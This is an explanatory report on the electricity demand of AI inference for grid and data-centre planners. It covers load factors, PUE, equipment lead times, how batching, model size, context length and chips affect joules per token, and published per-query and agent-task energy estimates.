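# The energy demand of frontier AI inference and what hardware estimates mean for data-centre power planning

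## What does a power planner need to know about AI?

Data centres do two kinds of work for AI services such as chatbots and coding assistants: training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Every chatbot reply requires inference, as does every step a coding agent takes on its own. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, so the token is a natural unit for counting inference work.

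To a power planner, training and inference differ mainly in their timing. A training run keeps its chips busy day and night until it ends, while the inference load rises and falls with user demand. An operator has to install enough chips for the busiest hour, so many of them are mostly idle at other times. Inference is already the larger load. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that training accounted for about 35% of the power that American AI servers drew in 2024 and projects that its share will fall to roughly 20% by 2030.

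Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026). AI-focused centres used about 155 TWh of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is the total it uses over time, measured in watt-hours (Wh). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a computer with eight advanced AI chips that trained a large model for eight hours. The chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts (kW, thousands of watts) and used 62 kilowatt-hours in total. Energy figures for single tokens are often given in joules.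 A joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

Power stations and large data centres run to megawatts (MW, millions of watts) and gigawatts (GW, billions). A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of 1 GW that never varies uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Real loads do vary. The load factor is average power over a period divided by peak power in the same period, and a site that peaks at 1 GW with a load factor of 60% uses

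1 GW × 0.60 × 8,760 h = 5,256 GWh, or about 5.3 TWh a year.

A planner can also work backwards from annual energy use to average power. The 485 TWh used by the world's data centres in a year works out at an average draw of 55 GW. The annual total doesn't show how far the peak rose above that average.

### From a chip to a grid connection

A site's size in megawatts depends on where along the wiring it is measured. The table gives the main terms, using the example of a hall with 1,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation the IEA treated as current in April 2026.

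| Term | Meaning | A figure for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | A chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU | 1,000 W rated power for one Blackwell chip (IEA) |
| Server | One computer, with accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and network links | Just over 4 kW, the average draw of an eight-GPU server in 2026 (Smith and colleagues) |
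| Rack | A cabinet of servers that takes up less than a square metre of floor | 130 kW for 72 Blackwell chips (IEA) |
| Rated power | The maximum sustained power a chip or server is designed for; for chips, the thermal design power (TDP) | 150–350 W for an ordinary server processor (Congressional Research Service) |
| IT power | Power drawn by servers, storage and network, without cooling and conversion losses | 130 MW for 1,000 Blackwell racks at full rating |
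| Facility power | Power drawn by the whole data centre | About 149 MW for the same racks at the PUE below |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Facility energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment | 1.145, the US average for AI sites in 2024 (Smith and colleagues) |
| Load factor | Average power divided by peak power over the same period | 75–90% for data centres (IEA) |

Multiplying the number of chips by their rated watts can underestimate or overestimate power demand. Seventy-two chips at 1,000 W come to 72 kW, little more than half of the rack's 130 kW; ordinary processors, networking and storage use the rest. The method can also overestimate demand because a rating is a maximum. Eight Blackwell chips have a combined rating of 8 kW, excluding the rest of the server, but the average draw in the table is only about half that, partly because the average includes older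 chips and partly because servers are idle much of the time.

PUE depends more on the building than on the chips. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best hyperscale sites (the very large ones that firms such as Google and Microsoft run) and 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites or those that companies run for themselves. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 would cut a site's electricity use by about a quarter. Operators largely determine PUE when they choose the cooling system and the location, and changing it later is expensive. The published figure is normally a yearly average. Cooling works hardest on hot afternoons, so on a grid that peaks in summer, a site's PUE at peak demand is probably higher than the published figure.

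Load factor needs the most care because it is easily confused with how much of its grid connection a data centre uses. Load factor is average demand as a share of the site's own peak. It is high because data centres run steadily, and the table's range of 75 to 90% is based on data from large British sites. Average demand is a much smaller share of the grid connection's capacity. The IEA reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit that does research for the power industry, found average connection use of 75% at the hyperscale sites it examined and 57% at smaller colocation sites, where tenants rent space in a shared building. Smith and colleagues use about 50% and add that the figure is poorly documented. The 60% in the sum above is therefore low for a load factor but about right for connection use. Connection use is lower because operators install servers gradually,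 keep spare capacity in case equipment fails, and request more capacity than they need when connections are scarce.

Estimates of data centres' connection capacity depend a good deal on how much of it they are assumed to use. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. They would hold about 44 GW of connection capacity if they use half of it on average, but only 29 GW if they use 75%. The 15 GW difference comes entirely from the assumed share, which few people have been able to check.

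### Peak megawatts at one substation

Engineers size lines, transformers and power stations for the hours of highest demand, even if much of that equipment then sits underused for the rest of the year. So the question a planner has to answer runs something like this: how many megawatts will this site draw at its peak, through this substation, in 2031? (A substation is the point where transformers step high-voltage power down for local use.)

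A power planner needs to know a data centre's peak demand, which can't be worked out from its annual energy use alone. A site that uses 1 TWh a year draws 114 MW if its load is perfectly steady, but peaks at 228 MW if its load factor is 50%. A substation with 150 MW of spare capacity could supply the site in the first case but not in the second.

National totals also hide local differences in demand. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity but more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. The IEA studied 21 large AI sites in the United States, each with a planned capacity between 600 MW and 5 GW, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many of the finished sites will draw far more power than the nearby city. A demand of 100 MW is roughly that of 80,000 American households, according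 to the Congressional Research Service.

Electricity use and peak demand can grow at different rates. Grid Strategies (2025), a US consultancy, found that forecasts had American electricity use growing by 5.7% a year over five years and peak demand by 3.7% a year, which would add 166 GW to the peak over that period. It thinks likely reasons for the gap are the steady running of data centres and changes in other customers' off-peak use. A planner who applied the energy growth rate to the peak would forecast an increase of about 265 GW, roughly 100 GW too much.

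What would a usable forecast contain? ESIG (2025), the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of power-system specialists, recommends that forecasters of large loads state five things:

- the share of forecast projects that enter service;
- the date when each load starts commercial operation;
- the peak it reaches once it is fully running;
- the path by which it climbs to that peak;
- its load factor and the shape of its demand over time.

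In a later report, ESIG (2026) asks for profiles covering all 8,760 hours of the year, because weather affects both demand and generation at the same time. Common practice is coarser. Markovic (2025), in *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, describes long-term planning as forecasting annual peaks for a whole power system, five to ten years ahead. Annual peaks are the right unit and the horizon is roughly right, but someone still has to divide the system's peak among substations.

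### Lead times

A developer can deliver a data centre in one to two years, but the equipment that supplies its power takes longer. In April 2026 the IEA put the average wait at two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine. Waits for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Fortune (2026) reported that technology companies typically ask for power within two years, while American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from connection request to commercial operation.

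The wait times are uncertain. Some buyers now pay to reserve factory slots long before their projects are approved, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, and others book with several suppliers at once. Part of the backlog may therefore be double-counted.

Power planners may have to commit to new generation before developers commit to the data centres that will use it. To have a new gas turbine running at the end of 2031, a utility has to order it around the end of 2026. The data centre's developer need not break ground until 2029 or 2030, and by then may have changed the design or picked another site. The choice of chips is also unknown, and it greatly affects the power each rack needs. By the IEA's figures, a rack of Nvidia's 2020 generation needed around 13 kW, a Blackwell rack needs 130 kW, and the announced Rubin design will reach 600 kW.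 Denser racks do not by themselves increase a site's total demand, since an operator with a fixed connection can install fewer of them, but they do affect how quickly a half-empty hall can reach full load.

Overestimating and underestimating demand both cost money. If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, its other customers may end up paying for idle equipment. If it builds too little, new customers will probably wait years for full service or get a provisional connection in the meantime, according to Fortune. Widespread blackouts are unlikely to be the immediate result, because utilities do not generally connect customers they cannot supply reliably.

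### The chain of estimation

Planners have to estimate AI's electricity demand because technology companies disclose little and, according to the IEA, there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how heavily people use AI. Working out how users' requests affect the need for new grid equipment takes four conversions: tokens to joules, chips to megawatts, megawatts to forecasts, and forecasts to grid investment.

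The energy per token depends on the model, the chip and the number of requests that share the chip. Multiplying joules per token by tokens per second gives watts. At 1 joule per token (a round number for illustration), a service that produces a million tokens a second draws 1 MW. A simple text query uses a fraction of a watt-hour and a long agent task uses far more, so the mix of work matters as much as the number of users. Such an estimate can easily leave out the energy used by training and by idle servers.

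Estimators can also start from the hardware. Smith and colleagues estimate the number of installed servers from analysts' figures for server and accelerator shipments, assuming that an AI server stays in use for five years. They multiply that number by an average power draw per server, add storage and networking, and multiply by PUE. The IEA's model also starts from shipments. These shipment figures are less certain than they look, because analysts partly infer the number of chips from revenue and an estimated average price, and companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, rarely disclose how many they install.

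To turn megawatts into a forecast, a planner also has to judge what will be running in 2030 or 2035. According to Smith and colleagues, chip orders give a view of only six months to two years ahead, while a planner who needs a gas turbine has to look five years out. *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's scenario study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, instead uses construction sites and announced projects. It warns against reading announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand. Cooling adds to a site's power draw, while a slow build-up, on-site generators and flexible operation can reduce what the grid has to supply.

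To turn a regional demand forecast into grid investment, grid operators and regulators have to allocate the demand to particular substations, decide which connection requests are serious, and settle who pays if the load fails to appear. Some errors in the earlier estimates hardly affect these decisions. In one scenario from Smith and colleagues, inference servers draw more power when idle and run harder than in the central case, which raises American data centres' electricity use in 2030 by more than 20%, from 649 TWh to 782 TWh. The grid connections they need stay at 148 GW, because the installed machines are the same and use more of the capacity that their operators had already requested.

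## What determines the energy used per token?

An eight-chip AI server draws about four times as much power at full load as when idle, but its output in tokens per second can vary thirtyfold or more. Most of the uncertainty in energy per token therefore comes from the output rate, which depends heavily on how the server divides its time among users.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a 2,000-token document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The server first runs all 2,000 tokens through the model in parallel, a phase called prefill. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy because the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on many tokens at once. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.) Prefill also fills the key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results for each token of the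 prompt. The model needs those results whenever it relates a new token to earlier ones, and storing them avoids recomputing them.

In the next phase, decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights and the user's whole KV cache from memory, but does only one token's worth of arithmetic with them. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) therefore describes prefill as heavy on computation and decode as heavy on memory traffic. InferenceX is a public benchmark of AI chips from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Large services often run the two phases on separate groups of chips, because prefill for new requests would otherwise keep interrupting the replies in progress.

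SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates the data traffic for GLM-5, an open Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. If each weight takes up 4 bits, producing one token for one user means moving about 21 GB. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips can move 64,000 GB a second, enough for about 3,000 tokens a second. The best result in the tests was only about 500, from specialised software that used 8-bit weights and so needed about twice the traffic. Much of the remaining gap comes from delays in starting and coordinating many small programs on the chips, which keep drawing power during those delays.

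In ordinary chat, decode uses most of the energy. Prefill can overtake it when the prompt is very long and the reply short.

### Sharing the work in a batch

A busy server processes requests from many users in batches. In each pass, it fetches the weights once and uses them to generate the next token for every request in the batch, so a batch of 100 produces 100 tokens.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, timed these passes on Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell. The results fell almost exactly on a straight line:

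time per pass = t₀ + t₁ × b

Here b is the number of requests in progress, t₀ is the fixed time for a pass, and t₁ is the extra time that each request adds. During decode each pass produces b tokens, so

energy per token = power × (t₀ ÷ b + t₁).

If t₀ is 10 milliseconds and t₁ is 0.05 milliseconds (round numbers for illustration), a request on its own needs 10.05 milliseconds of the chip's time per token. In a batch of 100, each token needs 0.15 milliseconds, and in a batch of 400 it needs 0.075. Larger batches save little more, because the time can't fall below 0.05 milliseconds. Power rises with batch size, but far more slowly than output. In the same tests, an idle chip drew 10–20% of its rated power. The draw jumped when work started, then climbed gradually as more requests arrived.

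Measured savings are smaller than in this example, partly because few tests start from a batch of one. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a two- to threefold difference on H100s between batches of 32 and 1,024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 saved about 25%.

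Memory usually limits batch size, since the chips have to hold the weights and every user's KV cache at once. Using more chips can therefore be more efficient. Chung and colleagues could fit only 64 requests when they ran GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one H100. With two H100s they could fit 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

### Model size and context length

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the model is split into separate blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. Using fewer parameters per token reduces arithmetic and memory traffic. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*.

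A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but its energy use does not fall in proportion. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen 3 model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with one that has 32 billion, all active. The first used 28% as much energy per token, although it had less than a tenth as many active parameters. One likely reason is that different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips still have to fetch most of the model to process a large batch. Total size also matters because every expert has to be held in memory. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more chips.

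Among Llama 3 models without experts, Niu and colleagues found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters multiplied energy per token by 7.3. Energy therefore grew much more slowly than the number of parameters, which rose seventyfold, although they call the growth "super-linear".

Context length is the total number of tokens in the prompt and reply. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate KV cache that grows with context length, so batching doesn't spread the memory traffic from reading the caches. A longer context therefore adds work to every pass and leaves memory for fewer users in the batch.

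The Qwen 3 32B results on a single B200 separate these two effects. In chat, where replies averaged 627 tokens, the chip could serve 512 requests at once and used 0.151 J per token. On science problems that called for long reasoning, replies averaged 7,035 tokens, and the chip could serve only 128 requests at once and used 0.312 J per token. Chat with a batch of 128 used 0.209 J per token. The smaller batch therefore raised energy per token by a factor of about 1.4, and the longer sequences raised it by a further factor of about 1.5.

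Long prompts can have a larger effect. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) collected output rates for open models on H100 servers. With 2,000-token replies, an eight-chip server running Llama 3.1 405B produced 3,662 tokens a second after 500-token prompts and 370 after 20,000-token prompts. Niu and colleagues measured roughly a threefold rise in energy per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

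Operators and model developers can limit this energy use in several ways. An operator can keep the KV cache from earlier turns of a conversation to avoid repeating the prefill. It can also buy chips with more memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but in the *AgentX* tests a server of B300s had room for almost twice as much KV cache (43 million tokens against 22 million), because the model's weights take up the same space on both. Model developers can shrink the cache itself. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as industrial production, cites DeepSeek's report that its V4 model needs about 10% of the KV cache of V3.2.

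### Precision, chips and response speed

Numerical precision is the number of bits used for each weight. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory traffic for the weights and makes room for a larger batch. Niu and colleagues found that this saved about 30% of the energy for Llama 3.1 405B under all three loads they tried. Chung and colleagues found that the result depended on batch size. With 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, partly because converting numbers between formats takes extra steps. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median saving was only 11%. The larger saving for Llama may be related to its size, since it doesn't fit on one of the four-chip servers Niu and colleagues used.

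Estimates of the efficiency gain from newer chips differ widely. At matched response speeds, the B200 used less energy per token than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons by Chung and colleagues, with a median saving of 35%. The H100 used less in a few cases with tight limits on response speed. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports much larger gains, based on InferenceX results, with GB300 racks achieving up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6.

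These results don't necessarily conflict. A GB300 rack links 72 chips into one system, while the university tests used at most eight. The "up to" figure also applies at the response speed where the older chips compare worst. *InferenceX v2* shows how much response speed matters even within the Blackwell generation. A chip in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in an eight-chip server when each user received 60 tokens a second, but the advantage nearly disappeared at 130. A forecaster who applied the 25-fold gain to a whole fleet would probably greatly underestimate its energy use.

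Faster replies use much more energy per token because they require smaller batches. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A fully loaded Blackwell rack draws about 1.8 kW per chip. At that draw, energy would rise from 0.3 J to 9 J per token, excluding cooling. The real increase is probably somewhat smaller, since chips draw less power with small batches. Some providers now charge extra for fast replies, so the average energy per token depends partly on how many customers pay for speed.

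### The formula and a worked example

All of these factors act through two quantities, the server's power and its rate of output:

energy per token = server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second

With power in watts, the answer is in joules. Oviedo and colleagues build their estimates on the same relation. They assume that a busy server with eight H100s averages 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum, or about 7 kW. At a PUE of 1.2 and 5,000 tokens a second, that gives

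7,000 W × 1.2 ÷ 5,000 = 1.7 J per token.

A server that uses about 1.7 J per token needs 840 J, or 0.23 Wh, for a 500-token reply. When the same server generates only 500 tokens a second, it uses 17 J per token and 2.3 Wh per reply, ten times as much.

Both rates are realistic for this hardware. In the data from Oviedo and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, produced 5,200 tokens a second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token replies, but only 720 with 5,000-token prompts and 500-token replies. The rate is uncertain even when the model, chips and text lengths are fixed. For Llama 3.1 405B in the same setting, two sources give 2,050 and 3,662 tokens a second, which differ by a factor of 1.8. By comparison, raising PUE from 1.1 to 1.5 would increase energy per token by only 36%.

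The formula describes a single busy server. To scale up to a fleet, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31, which raises the first result from 1.7 J to 2.2 J per token. The factor is the product of 1.08 for uneven demand, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for spare servers.

To account for uneven demand, they assume the load follows a smooth daily wave between 50% and 100% of capacity, averaging 75%. They also assume a server that draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at full load, with power rising linearly in between. Over a day, it uses 219.6 kWh, compared with 271.2 kWh at constant full load. The server therefore uses 81% of the energy to do 75% of the work, so each token takes 1.08 times as much energy as at constant full load (0.81 ÷ 0.75).

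The networking allowance has a firmer basis. Switches account for 8.15% of peak IT power in an Nvidia reference design, and the study rounds this up to 10%. The 10% allowance for spare servers is an assumption, though it is close to the 8% Google has reported for its fleet.

The allowance for uneven demand is probably the least reliable of the three. Patel, Chen and colleagues found that a chip's power draw jumps when work starts, so a half-busy server draws more than a proportional rule predicts. The rule still gives the right total if the operator packs requests on to as few servers as possible. With three-quarters of the servers full and a quarter idle, the average draw is 9.15 kW, the same as in the study's calculation. The allowance should be higher if the operator spreads requests evenly, or if the service is busy only in office hours and averages well below 75% load.

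### Laboratory results side by side

Published figures for joules per token can differ simply because they cover different equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* distinguishes two kinds. One divides a site's whole power budget, including cooling and power delivery, by the number of tokens. The other uses readings from the chips alone. The table lists chip readings from Chung and colleagues, then server figures calculated by applying the 70% power assumption to output rates collected by Oviedo and colleagues. Neither set includes cooling.

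| Model and task | Chips | Batch size | Joules per output token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 1 B200 | 512 | 0.15 | Chip readings |
| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 1 B200 | 128 | 0.21 | Chip readings |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 1 B200 | 128 | 0.31 | Chip readings |
| Qwen 3 235B (22B active), reasoning | 4 B200 | Large | About 0.4 | Chip readings |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 500-token prompts | 8 H100 | Full server | 0.5 | Calculated for the server |
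| Llama 3.1 405B, 500-token prompts | 8 H100 | Full server | 1.9 | Calculated for the server |
| DeepSeek-R1, 500-token prompts | 10 H100 | Full server | 6.7 | Calculated for the server |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 20,000-token prompts | 8 H100 | Full server | 19 | Calculated for the server |

Chung and colleagues attribute 50–70% of a data centre's power to accelerators. On that basis, estimating energy for the whole site means multiplying the chip readings by 1.4 to 2, which raises the first row from 0.15 J to between 0.2 and 0.3 J. This correction is small compared with the differences between the rows.

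*TokenPowerBench* reports much higher energy use per token for very large models. Niu and colleagues ran three of them on 16 H100s and tried different ways of dividing the work among the chips. The best and worst arrangements differed by about 40 J per token under a standard load and by more than 60 J under the heaviest. They report at most 63 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, while the data from Oviedo and colleagues show thousands for the same model on half as many chips. The model had to run across several servers, and the slower links between them may explain part of the gap. Results like these are useful for comparing settings, but they are a poor guide to how much energy a large commercial service uses.

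Energy per token also depends on which tokens are counted. The table uses output tokens, while some InferenceX rates also include the prompt. The choice makes only a modest difference for a short chat. But in the coding-agent traffic of Quilici and colleagues, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Dividing the energy of such a request by all its tokens gives a figure more than 200 times lower than dividing by the output tokens alone.

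### What idle time does to the figure

Most benchmarks keep the machines busy throughout the test. Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the data-centre certifier Uptime Institute, objected to this in May 2026. *The problem with energy per token* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) reports that the same AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on its configuration and use. A companion piece, *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026), contrasts the high utilisation behind published figures with ordinary companies' installations, where demand is uneven and servers may stand idle for long periods.

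To see the size of the effect in the worked example, suppose the server is always either fully busy, drawing 7 kW, or idle, drawing 2.7 kW. Its maximum output is 5,000 tokens a second, and the PUE is 1.2.

| Share of capacity in use | Average server power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 kW | 1.7 J |
| 75% | 5.9 kW | 1.9 J |
| 50% | 4.9 kW | 2.3 J |
| 25% | 3.8 kW | 3.6 J |
| 10% | 3.1 kW | 7.5 J |

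Idle time makes little difference until use falls below about half of capacity. *Position* reports that studies have observed use of 30–70%, which would put this server between 2.0 and 3.2 J per token. A company that buys its own server and uses it for a tenth of the day would use 7.5 J per token, more than four times the benchmark figure. These numbers are on the low side for a server that handles a few requests at a time all day, because it would run small batches at well above idle power.

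Oviedo and colleagues raise almost the opposite objection, that many published estimates are too high because they come from tests without batching or other standard software improvements. They find that these estimates overstate the energy used by large services by a factor of 4 to 20. They work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but their explanation fits the universities' batch-size measurements. Both objections can be right because they concern different installations. Testing one request at a time overstates the energy use of a large shared service, while testing a full server understates the energy use of a company whose machines are mostly idle.

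A power planner can partly avoid the problem by counting idle power separately. In the example, each server draws 2.7 kW even when idle and uses another 0.86 J for every token it produces, before cooling. The first part depends on how many servers are switched on, and only the second depends on traffic. The benchmark figure of 1.7 J is a reasonable basis for estimating peak demand, since most servers are busy at the peak. Multiplying it by a year's tokens would underestimate annual energy use, because the figure leaves out the power that servers draw while idle.

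## How much energy do real queries and agent tasks use?

Companies that disclose the energy use of their AI services usually give it per query, meaning one message from a user and the model's reply. Google, OpenAI and researchers at Microsoft have published figures close to 0.3 Wh. These figures are for short text exchanges, and a single instruction to a coding agent can use hundreds of times as much energy.

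### The published figures

Only Google's figure is known to come from measurements across a working service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power draw of the machines assigned to the Gemini app in May 2025, including those that run supporting models to classify and route prompts. They divided the energy by the number of prompts and arrived at 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt:

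- 0.14 Wh for accelerators while they are working;
- 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory in the host machines;
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines kept in reserve;
- 0.02 Wh for cooling, power conversion and other overhead.

The total excludes training, networks and the user's device. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure using the method of a typical benchmark, counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. They got 0.10 Wh, less than half the full figure.

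Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post on 10 June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomes having a number but points out that Altman did not specify the model, the length of the query, the equipment counted, or whether "average" means the mean or the median.

Oviedo and colleagues calculated the Microsoft figure, a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Their 2025 preprint gave 0.34 Wh, which the IEA quotes. They assume a 500-token prompt and a median reply of 300 tokens, on open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The 0.31 Wh figure includes cooling but not their allowances for uneven demand and spare servers. Adding those allowances gives about 0.37 Wh, which is fairer to compare with Google's 0.24 Wh.

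Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published two estimates of energy use per query. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) gave 0.3 Wh, replacing a widely repeated claim of 3 Wh. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The newer figure includes some of the energy used to develop the model, so the difference doesn't show that queries now use twice as much energy. Ostrovsky doesn't say how much of the figure is development energy. If it were 20–35%, the range that Smith and colleagues give for training's share of AI server power, the reply itself would use 0.4 to 0.5 Wh.

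| Source | Energy | Date | Type of query | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | February 2025 | Typical ChatGPT query | Estimate for inference |
| Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | 0.24 Wh | May 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | Accelerators, hosts, idle reserve, overhead |
| Altman (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues (Microsoft) | 0.31 Wh | 2026 | Median, 300-token reply | Servers and overhead, without idle reserve |
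| Ostrovsky (Epoch AI) | 0.6 Wh | July 2026 | 100-word message to a free chatbot | Inference and a share of development |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover different models and equipment, and neither Google nor OpenAI has said how long its typical query is. Mistral, a French developer, also published figures for a 400-token reply in July 2025, but they cover emissions and water use, not electricity.

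Companies have disclosed little more since then. Google's 2026 environmental report, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, repeats that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months, the same drop Elsworth and colleagues reported for the year to May 2025. Our World in Data noted in July 2026 that most technology companies had still released no detailed analysis. When efficiency changes this fast, a figure from mid-2025 is a poor guide to how much energy the same query uses at the end of 2026.

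### Why benchmark figures came out too high

Older estimates were often several times higher. Oviedo and colleagues compared some of them with their own results, and the table shows four of the comparisons. Where they could, they adjusted the model-specific figures to H100 chips and 8-bit weights. The second column contains estimates and measurements that ignore how large services run, and the third contains measurements on busy, batched systems.

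| Model | Without batching | Measured with batching | Oviedo and colleagues | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.04–0.05 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 times |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.11 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, short replies | 2.25 Wh | None given | 0.63 Wh | 4 times |
| "Average ChatGPT query" | 2.9 Wh | 0.24 Wh (Google, for Gemini) | 0.31 Wh | 9 times |

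The 1.01 Wh for Llama comes from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark run by Hugging Face and Salesforce. It processes one request at a time so that models can be compared on equal terms, which means it saves no energy through batching. It also does not use the kind of serving software that commercial services use to schedule requests. The two middle rows are 2025 IEA estimates based on similar assumptions, and the 2.9 Wh is a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries.

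These comparisons are stronger evidence that there is an overestimate than of its exact size. For Mixtral, the batched measurement is almost double the calculated figure, and using it as the baseline would cut the overestimate from 21 times to 11. Most of the measurements also cover only the chips. In Google's data, total energy was 1.72 times the energy of the active accelerators. Applying that factor to the Llama measurements gives 0.07 to 0.09 Wh, which agrees well with the calculation.

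Running a benchmark one request at a time, without batching, usually causes a larger error than leaving out cooling and host machines, so correcting for that equipment is not enough to make the energy estimate accurate.

### Reasoning, long documents and video

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the server has to generate every token of those steps even if the user never sees them. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the median energy use for such a query is 3.91 Wh, 13 times their figure for an ordinary chat reply. The median output is 5,000 tokens. The 3.91 Wh estimate is probably somewhat low, because they had speed measurements only for outputs of up to 4,000 tokens and assumed that servers don't slow down beyond that.

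The calculated figure for DeepSeek-R1 alone is 10.6 Wh. A test on newer B200 chips measured 7.45 Wh per reply, with replies averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on an H100 by multiplying by 2.8, because the B200 is 2.8 times as fast. This overestimates the H100's energy use because the B200 also draws more power. Chung and colleagues' median energy saving of 35% would imply a factor of about 1.5 and a result of 11 Wh.

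Long prompts take more energy to prefill. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which Our World in Data reproduces, are 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000 words. Energy rises faster than length in these estimates because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

The IEA gives the energy use of images and video only as multiples of a short text query. A high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. If the text query uses 0.3 Wh, an image would need about 3 Wh and a video from tens to several hundred watt-hours. Neither Google's median nor Microsoft's covers images or video.

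### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model plans a task, uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each step requires running the model on a prompt at least once. The IEA estimates that an agent task uses 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it.

Both estimates are based on one open model with 70 billion parameters, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The IEA took the model's energy readings from AI Energy Score, with reasoning off and on, and scaled them up by the number of tokens in a task of four to six calls. With reasoning on, a single text answer used 7.6 Wh, so the estimated 50 Wh for the task is the energy of between six and seven such answers.

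The IEA says the estimates indicate only an order of magnitude. They leave out the energy used by host machines and cooling, which makes them too low, perhaps by a factor of about 1.7 if Google's proportions apply. They also rely on a benchmark that doesn't represent optimised commercial services, which probably makes them too high by a larger factor. The number of calls matters just as much, and four to six calls is low for a coding agent.

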